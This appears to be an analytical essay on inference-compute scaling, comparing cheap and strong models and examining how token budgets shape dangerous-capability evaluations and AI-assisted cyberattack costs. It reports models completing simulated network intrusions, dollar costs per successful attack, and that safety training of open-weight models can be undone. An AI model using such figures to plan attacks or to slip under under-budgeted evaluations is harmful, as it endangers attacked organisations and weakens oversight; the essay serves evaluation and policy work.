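OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, so age doesn't confound the comparison between them. The larger model took nine times as much training compute but uses only 5.1 billion active parameters per token, compared with 3.6 billion for the smaller one. The larger model scored higher at every token budget.

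Ruiloba Portilla then measured how much each model's score rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service requests, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, though its advantage did not exactly track Epoch AI's difficulty ratings. One plausible explanation is that the smaller model can already solve many problems on easier tests, so extra tokens help it finish the rest.

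The post describes three levels of reasoning effort, but its appendix lists data for only the low and high ones. Each slope is therefore based on only two points, and the ratio of two slopes could change a lot if someone repeated the runs. The post also says that inference replaces training most effectively on harder, longer tasks, but its results suggest the opposite. If the larger model gains more from each extra token on hard tasks, giving both models more tokens widens the gap between them on those tasks.

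### From tokens to compute and money

A factor of 14.4 in tokens is a factor of 14.4 in compute only if the two models cost the same per token. A smaller model needs fewer operations for each one, and the GPQA comparison doesn't give the models' sizes. Under the rule of 2N FLOP per token, the conversion looks like this:

| Active parameters of the weaker model | Extra tokens | Extra inference compute |
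|---|---|---|
| Same as the stronger model | 14.4 times | 14.4 times (1.2 OOM) |
| 3.6 for every 5.1, as with gpt-oss | 14.4 times | 10 times (1.0 OOM) |
| 1 for every 3.2 | 14.4 times | 4.5 times (0.7 OOM) |
| 1 for every 10 | 14.4 times | 1.4 times (0.2 OOM) |

The third row assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 finding that the best model size grows roughly with the square root of training compute. A model trained with ten times the compute would then be 3.2 times larger. The bottom row assumes that both models trained on the same amount of text, as in the experiment by Snell and colleagues.

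A developer can also weigh the extra inference compute against the training compute it saves. Suppose the two models took 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP to train and follow the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The weaker model saves 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in training but needs about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ more FLOP for each run of the test, so the extra inference would equal the saving after about 40 million runs. Someone who rents the model benefits from the saving only through a lower price.

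For that customer, the weaker model is cheaper only if its tokens cost less than one fourteenth as much, as some models' tokens do. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) lists $1.20 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at peak rates and $20 for Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, the weaker model's 1.6 million tokens would cost $1.92 and the stronger model's 111,300 tokens $2.23. If the weaker model instead needed the headline's 1.4 OOM more tokens, its bill would be about $3.36, and the stronger model would be cheaper. This example only illustrates the arithmetic, because the training compute gap between these two models and the number of tokens each would write are unknown.

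The number of tokens matters as much as their price. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost in runs with reasoning switched on. Models differ widely in how many tokens they generate, so list prices can mislead. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites work by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more in about a third of 336 comparisons. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, although other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000.

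Small models can also be less efficient than their parameter counts suggest. To write each token, a chip has to read a stored record of the earlier text, called the KV cache. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Kinetics* that doubling the parameters of a model in Alibaba's open Qwen3 family enlarges this cache by a factor of only 1.18, so a small model has almost as much cache to read as one twice its size. The total amount read grows with the square of the text's length, so a chain of thought 14 times as long requires about 200 times as much reading.

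When Sadhukhan and colleagues included this cost, they found that on AIME problems it was best to move up to a model of about 14 billion parameters before using more of the budget on longer reasoning or more attempts. Smaller models had looked competitive when only FLOP were counted. In another model family, the threshold was 7 billion parameters.

Roberts and colleagues give nearly the opposite advice to developers who plan to sample repeatedly, recommending models much smaller than the Chinchilla law's optimum and trained on far more text. They calculate that one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model takes as much compute as ten from a 7-billion-parameter model, and that the extra samples more than make up for the loss in quality. They ignored memory use, assumed a perfect verifier, and fitted their formula to models with under a billion parameters on easy tasks with short answers. The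 KV cache stays small when answers are short, so both results may be right for their own conditions.

### Cheap models against Claude Opus 5.5

Yang and colleagues compared the models by cost in dollars. They gave five low-cost models extra inference and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once, on 350 tasks fixed in advance. In one setup, a model wrote three answers in parallel and judged its own answers. In another, it criticised and revised its own answer. All calls counted towards the cost. The table shows the best result from any low-cost model, which always came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

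| Tasks | Opus 5.5, one answer | Best low-cost result |
|---|---|---|
| 60 mathematics problems | 57 solved, $0.103 each | 52 solved, $0.176 each (three answers and a judge) |
| 100 programming problems | 93 solved, $0.028 each | 99 solved, $0.013 each (one answer) |
| 160 tasks in simulated apps | 148 solved, $0.097 each | 82 solved, $0.020 each (a choice of two plans) |
| 30 command-line tasks | 13 solved, $1.93 each | 3 solved, $0.307 each (one answer) |

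With the extra inference, Flash solved 52 of the 60 mathematics problems instead of 46. This closed about half the gap with Opus, which still solved five more. At DeepSeek's peak rates, Flash then cost more than Opus. At the off-peak rate, it would cost $0.088 per problem, slightly less than Opus. With only 60 problems, the gain could be partly luck.

Flash is a cheap model that was already good at programming, since it did well without any extra inference. Opus also solved 99 problems once a missing software library was added to the test environment. GPT-OSS-120B is a better example of extra inference making up for a weaker model. Choosing between two programs raised its score from 91 to 97, close to Opus's corrected score, but at almost twice the cost.

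A model with a lower price per token can cost more per answer. GLM-5, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, costs less than a sixth as much per output token as Opus. But a single attempt at a mathematics problem cost $0.175 with GLM-5, compared with $0.103 with Opus, and GLM-5 solved only 39 of the 60 problems.

The app and command-line results are less conclusive because Flash spent much less than Opus on them. Spending more might have helped, but the study's methods did not use extra money well. When Flash reviewed its own work every two steps, the number of app tasks it solved dropped from 78 to 55. The other models often failed to produce a usable plan, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well a working multi-plan system would do.

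In computer security, a cheaper model given several attempts can outperform a stronger one. On *CWE-bench*, the set of software flaws from the previous section, Flash solved more tasks in at least one of four attempts than GPT-6 Astra solved in a single attempt, at about one twenty-fourth of the cost. Using Flash this way would still require a good test to identify the successful repair.

*Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested 26 models on reading reports about cyberattacks and writing rules to detect them. GLM-5.3-flash scored 0.743 in a run that cost $2, while Claude Opus 5 scored 0.690 for $50, so which model counts as the weaker one depends on the task. The rank correlation between cost and score was 0.64 across all 26 models, but only 0.14 among the best ten.

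### Where substitution fails

Extra attempts can't help if the chance of success is zero. In the study by Yang and colleagues, four of the five low-cost models solved none of the command-line tasks, so their scores are no evidence that retries would help. A model's size may cause some of these limits. Ruiloba Portilla cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models below a critical size could not learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks had used up their capacity.

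Tasks with many dependent steps are difficult for a different reason, which is that one mistake can ruin the result. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses a simple model of such tasks, in which a model that gets each step right with probability p finishes t steps with probability p^t. Suppose a weaker model gets 99% of steps right and a stronger one 99.9%. Over 500 steps, the weaker model finishes 0.7% of the time and the stronger one 61%. The weaker model would need about 140 independent attempts and a perfect verifier to match a single attempt by the stronger one. Over 1,000 steps, it would need more than 10,000 attempts. No fixed ratio of inference compute makes these two models equivalent, because the ratio needed grows with the length of the task.

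If the weaker model can check every step and retry a failed one once, its success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, above the stronger model's 99.9%, for about 1% more compute. Real agents fall between this case and the one without checks, because they sometimes notice and correct their mistakes. Their accuracy can also change over a long task. To retry a step, an agent must be able to undo it. In the simulated apps, an agent's actions changed the environment, so Yang and colleagues let the models compare several plans but carry out only one.

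Without a reliable check, a weaker model may produce the right answer but fail to select it. In the same study, the low-cost models wrote three programs for each programming problem, and 457 of the 500 sets contained a correct one. Testing the programs on the examples that came with each problem identified a correct program in 453 sets. When the model itself chose, it selected a correct program in 376 sets, mostly because it often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first program in those cases raised the total to 437. The mathematics problems had no examples to run. Qwen3-Next, a small model from Alibaba, produced a correct answer to 38 of these problems but submitted a correct answer to only 30.

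Serial revision has a similar problem. Snell and colleagues trained a model to correct its mistakes, but when it kept revising, it turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones. They had to add a vote or a learned scorer to choose among the versions.

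## How does the compute budget change what a safety evaluation finds?

Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a company's network, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Each test run has a token budget, and a run that hasn't succeeded when the budget runs out counts as a failure. If a larger budget would have produced more successes, the model's score is only a lower bound on what it can do.

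Suppose an attack takes at least 12 million tokens, and a tester stops every run at 2.5 million. The model will fail every time, however many runs the tester does. A hundred failures in a hundred independent runs would normally rule out a success rate above about 3%, but here they rule it out only for runs capped at 2.5 million tokens. The same model might succeed on its first attempt if it were allowed 20 million.

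A safety evaluation can miss a capability if its compute budget is too small. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a test called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with a 10-million-token limit would have suggested that none could. In a separate set of shorter hacking exercises, models needed at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks.

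A low score can also be accurate, since more tokens won't help a model that lacks the necessary knowledge or keeps repeating the same mistake. An evaluator can start to tell whether the budget or the model is limiting the score by raising the budget and checking whether the score rises.

### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, published by AISI in June 2026, tested six models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in its main experiment. The paper also includes earlier results from The Last Ones (five models) and from 71 capture-the-flag tasks (ten models), in which an agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The newest model in these cyber tests was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

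In the main experiment, all the models used the same simple scaffold. When the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers in a run, but a second model ended the run if three or more answers in a row meant the same thing. Each model attempted each task five times under each of two feedback conditions.

The token budget covered both what the model read and what it wrote. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of context at every step uses 10 million tokens in about 100 steps, so these budgets allow fewer steps than their size suggests.

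| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line work) | 86 | up to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1 |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6 |
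| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | not compared | 50M | – | – |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not compared | 100M | – | – |

The average gain is the rise in score between the usual budget and the one in the study. The last column divides this gain by the logarithm of the increase in budget. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget grew by a factor of only 1.4, so it gained more per tenfold increase in tokens than Humanity's Last Exam did. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable, because it rests on twelve tasks and the gain varied a lot between models.

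AISI also reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. This is consistent with the table, which starts from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens. The 25% is probably a relative increase rather than 25 percentage points, because AISI gives a similar figure of 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where the paper's average gains were only about 12 percentage points.

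The researchers counted a model as having levelled off if its score was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the test. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. On HealthBench, every model had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones, probably because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early in the attack and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

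### Feedback and repeated answers

In one condition, the model received only a message that its answer had been saved. In the other, it was told whether each answer was correct, and the run ended at the first correct one. The cyber tests used only the condition with correctness feedback.

Letting models submit more than once raised scores on all five main benchmarks, even without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 9 points without feedback and 25 with it. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 13 points without feedback and 16 with it. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to success on the other three benchmarks, although on TerminalBench most of the gain required only 5 submissions with feedback, compared with 14 without it.

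Even the condition without feedback assumes a verifier, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. Counting only the first or last answer lowered scores on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models tended to reach a good answer and then replace it with a worse one. So a score from these curves is a lower bound for a user who can recognise a correct answer, but may be too high for one who can't.

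Whether a test should give the model feedback on its attempts depends on the danger being tested. Feedback is realistic for cyber tests, since an attacker can check an exploit by running it. Someone following a model's instructions for a biological experiment may have to wait weeks for a result, and may not know which step went wrong.

### One long run or ten short ones

The researchers also compared serial with parallel scaling using the same total number of tokens. They gave a model either one run with the whole budget or ten independent runs with a tenth of the budget each, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded.

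| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Parallel runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where answers are short and a tenth of the budget is enough. They helped much less on the other three, where the model works in a persistent environment and each new run has to start over. On FrontierMath, the difference was a third of one task, and the three newest models tested there did better with one long run.

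The ten-run scores measure coverage, which counts the best of the ten answers, so they also require a verifier to pick that answer out. HealthBench does this with a scoring guide written by doctors, but a patient has no comparable way to choose. The large gain on that benchmark is therefore an upper limit on how much parallel runs would help a real user.

The study didn't make this comparison for the cyber tests. But dividing 30 million tokens among ten attempts at The Last Ones would leave 3 million for each, far less than any model needed to finish it. An evaluator testing for a long attack should therefore make sure each run is long enough before adding more runs.

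### Newer models and fixed budgets

At equal token budgets, newer models scored higher on most benchmarks. The researchers attributed this mainly to newer models solving more tasks, often harder ones, and solving them more consistently. Newer models also used fewer tokens on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

A compute budget large enough for one generation of models can be too small for the next. On FrontierMath, the scores of Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off at smaller budgets than those of most of their successors. An evaluator who had set the limit where those two models levelled off would have missed some of the later models' gains.

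It is less clear that newer models gain more from each additional token. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the rank correlation between a model's release date and the slope of its curve was 0.94, where 1 means that every newer model had a steeper curve. The correlation was 0.60 on TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Newer models may have improved mainly at using long runs with tools, and less at using long reasoning to answer a question. That would also fit the lack of a consistent trend in the data from Ruiloba Portilla, whose main analysis covered no agent tasks.

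### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026 AISI examined how many tokens an agent needs for tasks of different lengths. It used 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures how well agents complete long tasks. For each task, it compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The results follow a power law:

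tokens needed ≈ c × (human time)^b

Here c is a constant and b lies between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a one-hour task takes roughly 18 to 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI's rough examples (thousands of tokens for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's) rise faster than this, so they are only a loose guide. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend. The data include only tasks that some agent solved, which may leave out some of the tasks that need the most tokens.

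A fixed compute budget cuts off the longest tasks first, so it can lower a model's estimated time horizon. The time horizon is how long a task can be, in human working time, for the model to still complete it with a given reliability. On AISI's cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated horizon at 80% reliability from about 2 hours to about 14. A safety rule that took effect at 8 hours would apply to the same model when tested with the larger budget but not with the smaller one.

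The horizon grew sevenfold for a twentyfold increase in tokens. If tokens were the only limit, a power law with an exponent b no greater than 1 would imply that the horizon grew at least twentyfold. Longer tasks therefore seem to be harder for these models in other ways too. The comparison is rough, because the power law describes the successes that used the fewest tokens, while the horizon requires success 80% of the time.

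The budget also changes how fast progress appears to be. Using 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A trend 60% steeper would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9 months.

There are two reasons to treat these estimates with caution. First, AISI had earlier defended its 2.5-million-token limit by saying that, without it, models solved too many tasks for AISI to calculate a horizon. The newer statistical method can still produce one, but probably few of the tasks are hard enough to support a 14-hour horizon. Second, AISI appears to have estimated the low-budget results by counting any success after 2.5 million tokens as a failure. METR (2026) points out that a curve taken from one long run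 matches a set of separate runs only if the agent's expectations about its budget don't affect how it works. An agent told it had 2.5 million tokens might plan less and submit sooner. METR says the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

High token use on long tasks may reflect the size of the tasks rather than growing waste. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) separates two reasons why inference costs are rising. Models may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more for a person to do, or they may be spending more relative to the human cost of the same task. The post predicts a roughly linear relationship between task length and compute, which is close to what AISI later measured. If the relationship is exactly linear (b = 1), the number of tokens per hour of human work stays constant, so an evaluator could set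 a token budget per human hour instead of one limit for every task.

### Gains beyond the training range

In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) asks whether a reasoning model keeps improving when it gets more compute per task than it used in training, which he calls compute extrapolation. A model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens might gain nothing beyond that length, or it might keep improving up to a million tokens or more. The same question applies to the number of agents when models are trained to work in groups.

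Tillman measures extrapolation from a baseline of N FLOP, chosen so that tasks using N FLOP or less make up 99% of total training compute. The 99% rule prevents one unusually large task from setting the baseline, since a model is unlikely to learn much from a single task. The rule works only if the other tasks together use enough compute. In Tillman's example, most tasks use 10¹⁷ FLOP and one uses 10²¹, so training would need about a million of the smaller tasks to keep the large one from setting the baseline.

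He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which the score stops rising. If a model improves until it uses 20 times N and no further, its ceiling is 20. To find the slope, a developer fits a curve f to the scores at budgets up to N and extends it. At a larger budget x, the slope is the number p for which

actual score = f(N) + p × [f(x) − f(N)]

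If p is 1, the model keeps improving at the rate seen within the training range, and if p is 0, extra compute adds nothing. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and the fitted curve predicts 70% at 100 times N. If the model scores 60% there, p is 0.5.

Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 gained little from compute beyond their training range, and that developers began to achieve compute extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps just in some domains. If he is right, safety testing no longer has a natural stopping point. A developer could test a model with a ceiling of 1 up to N and know that longer runs would add little. But if the ceiling is in the thousands, which he considers possible, even a very expensive test might stop well short of the model's best performance.

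Only the developer knows N, so outsiders can't check this directly. AISI's curves show that some models still improve at 50 million tokens, but not whether that is more than those models used on a task in training.

### Choosing and reporting a budget

The right compute budget depends on what the test is for. A small budget shows what a casual user could do, while ruling out a danger requires a budget at least as large as a determined attacker could use. To track progress, an evaluator needs to give every model the same budget and scaffold. A low limit can help here, because if nearly every model solves every task at a high budget, the scores no longer separate them.

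METR describes several ways to summarize a curve of score against compute budget as a single number, each with a weakness. The score at a fixed budget leaves out gains at larger budgets. The score at the plateau requires the curve to flatten, and the budget needed to reach a fixed score has no finite value for a model that never reaches it. The slope is useful while the curve is still rising, but it can change as the budget grows.

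Another option is to compare the model with a person. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest amount of money at which an agent does at least as well as a human with the same budget. Currently, agents usually do better on small budgets and humans on large ones. Once a model beats people at every budget, this measure stops working too.

Noam Brown, who helped develop OpenAI's o1, argues that single-number benchmarks hide trends that matter for safety. He proposes publishing the full curve of performance against compute, and updating benchmarks and developers' preparedness frameworks for realistic high-compute use. He makes this case in the abstract of *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML that followed a workshop talk on the same subject in April 2026.

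*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* makes a similar recommendation and adds that evaluators should explain how they spent the compute. Readers need to know how many runs a model made, how many answers it could submit and what feedback it received. METR would also tell the agent its budget and scoring rule, and would count other expenses, such as the cost of running experiments. Reporting both tokens and dollars would help, because a run that is too expensive for most attackers today may become affordable as prices fall.

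AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the hardest tasks a model can solve stop getting harder as its compute budget grows. If they do, that is some evidence that the budget is large enough, but only for that scaffold and set of tasks. With a scaffold that has better memory, the same model might keep solving harder tasks as its budget grows.

### The cost of longer tests

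One objection to such tests is their cost. Five runs on each of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks would take 17.75 billion tokens per model if every run used its full 50 million. At the Claude Opus 5 prices used earlier, just reading that many tokens would cost about $9,000 from the cache or $89,000 at the full input price. The actual bill would be lower because successful runs end early.

That is affordable for a large developer or a government, but costs rise quickly with longer tasks. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not. Running the same 71 tasks five times each, at a billion tokens per run, would cost twenty times as much as before, or between about $180,000 and $1.8 million. Long serial runs are also slow, however many chips the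 tester has.

Evaluators can save money by using large budgets selectively. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, so that money would have been better spent on the capture-the-flag tasks, where every model was still improving. Evaluators can also start with short runs and continue only those that fail. The longest tasks need the largest budgets, and evaluators can roughly predict which tasks those are from how long humans take to complete them.

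Evaluators could instead forecast high-budget results from low-budget runs, which takes less compute. AISI says it is developing methods to do this but has not yet published results. Schaeffer and colleagues' forecasting method covers repeated independent attempts but not longer runs.

Forecasting is most useful, and hardest, when a model has never completed an attack at the budgets tested. A score of zero with 2.5 million tokens doesn't show whether the model would succeed with 30 million or never. Partial progress can help an evaluator make a forecast. In The Last Ones, an evaluator can count how many of the 32 steps a model completes at each budget and see whether that number is still growing. But one step may stop the model completely, and a forecast based on the earlier steps wouldn't reveal it. Until someone tests such forecasts against actual long runs, they are better for deciding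 how to allocate an evaluation budget than for declaring a model safe.

### What developers disclose

Many published results don't include enough information to tell how much a larger budget might matter. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reviewed 61 sources for the seven benchmarks, including research papers, leaderboards and developers' reports on their own models. It found no token budget in 42 of them (69%), no time limit in 47 and no cost limit in 57. Almost half didn't state how many answers a model could submit.

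Reporting of token limits varies even within one company. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview gave a limit of 1 million tokens per task for TerminalBench but none for SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's reports on GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave no token limit for HealthBench. Most of these are general capability tests, so developers may keep more detailed records for their dangerous-capability tests.

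A developer can also disclose the budget it used without committing to a minimum. Developers' safety frameworks describe which capabilities would require stronger safeguards, and a framework could specify how much compute a model must receive before the developer concludes that it lacks such a capability. AISI says leading providers are now adopting robust evaluation and reporting practices, but it doesn't name the providers or mention a required budget. Brown's call to update these frameworks suggests he thinks they don't yet deal adequately with high-compute use. There is therefore no clear evidence that any major developer's framework sets a minimum token budget, although some governance proposals would require developers to declare the budgets they use.

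## Who can misuse a model that improves with spending?

An evaluator has to know something about the attackers to choose a realistic budget for a misuse test. An attacker needs access to a model, money for inference, enough skill to direct the model, and a way to tell whether its output works. Inference scaling affects all four. A person with more money can get better results from the same model, and an agent that works alone for hours needs less guidance than a chatbot. Paying for many attempts only helps an attacker who can recognise a successful one. If a weaker model that anyone can download succeeds often enough over many runs, restricting access to the stronger model does less to prevent misuse.

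Most of the measurements come from computer security, where a program can check automatically whether an attack worked.

### What a successful attack costs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its own private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of acting and reading the result. Both condensed the earlier part of long runs.

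The newer models kept improving at large budgets, while the older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. AISI warns that it did too few runs to estimate success rates precisely. It also couldn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's, though models with the same type of scaffold differed in how well they used large budgets.

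AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs cost less than $1 for easy tasks, up to $20 for medium and most hard ones, and nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. An attacker also has to pay for failed runs, so Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, much like the cost per correct answer described earlier.

On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget per run grew. Very short runs almost never succeed, and very long ones waste tokens on attempts that have already gone wrong. An attacker who doesn't care which company they break into would choose the budget with the lowest cost per success, but one who wants a particular target might spend far more.

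AISI tests longer attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. On The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network described earlier, GPT-4o's scores level off early, while the newest models' scores climb steeply past 1 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. With 100 million tokens per run, the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was still improving at that limit.

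AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table also includes Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI introduced in December 2026.

| Model | Range | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 runs |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
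| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

A 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, a model that completes the attack in three runs out of ten would cost about $280 per success, and one that completes it in six out of ten would cost about $140. Mythos Preview's price may differ. A human expert who needed 20 hours would cost $2,000 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour.

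Zero Energy has stronger defences than the earlier ranges and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run cost about $50 and that AISI had expected the range to withstand every model released in 2026.

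The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection software but no security team to respond to alerts. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve them.

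These models still often fail against real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a benchmark of real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found several previously unknown flaws that Sol had missed, but most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. Neither model solved any in the hardest category.

Money is therefore a weak barrier to the attacks that these models can complete, since most people can afford a few hundred dollars. It is a stronger barrier to longer attacks. At GPT-6.2 Astra's average of about $2.30 per million tokens, a run of a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, and a hundred such runs would cost about $230,000. A criminal group or a government could pay that, but few individuals could.

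Falling costs lower the barrier further. The median cost of completing Zero Energy fell by about 60% from one Astra version to the next. Newer models can also do the same work with fewer tokens, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports some of the largest token savings on capture-the-flag tasks.

### How much skill an attacker still needs

In 2025 RAND, an American research institute, tested how much AI chatbots helped people solve hacking challenges. The participants included novices and technical users, some with a background in computer security. They had up to eight hours and some of the best chatbots of August 2025, but almost none solved the harder challenges. The benefit from AI was not statistically significant.

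Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, using Sonnet and Opus models available in April 2026. The agent solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful security knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process stopped responding.

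The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from inference compute, because RAND changed the model and also replaced a chatbot with an agent. But the agent did most of what a skilled user would otherwise have done, and that requires many steps and therefore many tokens. So inference compute can replace some human skill when a model is good enough to work alone.

An attacker may still need skill for the parts these tests leave out. The RAND challenges had no active defenders, and AISI's ranges give the model a starting point inside or close to the network. In a real attack, someone has to gain that first access and avoid detection.

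### Where attackers can check the results

An attacker can check an exploit by running it, so repeated attempts on software take little effort. AISI found that extra compute helps most where agents can verify their own work and has little effect where feedback is missing or late, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*.

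In biology, someone may have to grow cells or run a physical experiment to find out whether a plan works. The cost of checking then has to go into the cost per success:

cost per success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / chance of success

Suppose an attempt costs $10 in tokens and has a 5% chance of success. If checking is free, each success costs $200 on average. If every check takes three weeks and $2,000 of laboratory work, each success costs $40,200 on average, and someone who checks one attempt at a time will need an average of 60 weeks.

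Now suppose that ten times as much reasoning doubles the chance of success to 10%. If checking is free, the cost per success rises from $200 to $1,000, so the cheaper attempts are the better choice. With laboratory checks, the cost falls from $40,200 to $21,000. Slow checks therefore reduce the value of repeated attempts and increase the value of better planning. All these figures are invented, and it isn't known whether longer reasoning improves laboratory success by anywhere near this much.

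AISI and Irregular have measured the software side of this contrast in simulated attacks. The biological side is an inference from how slow and expensive experiments are. AISI's closest measurement is HealthBench, where extra tokens barely raised scores, but that benchmark tests written medical advice, not laboratory work.

Biological misuse may be within reach even though experiments are slow. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, states that AI systems were already helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. This finding concerns skill and doesn't show how AI's help changes with a larger inference budget.

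### Can an open model replace a restricted one?

A developer can limit who uses its strongest model, monitor requests and ban accounts. It loses that control over an open-weight model, because anyone can download the parameters and run a copy privately. Users can also undo much of the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

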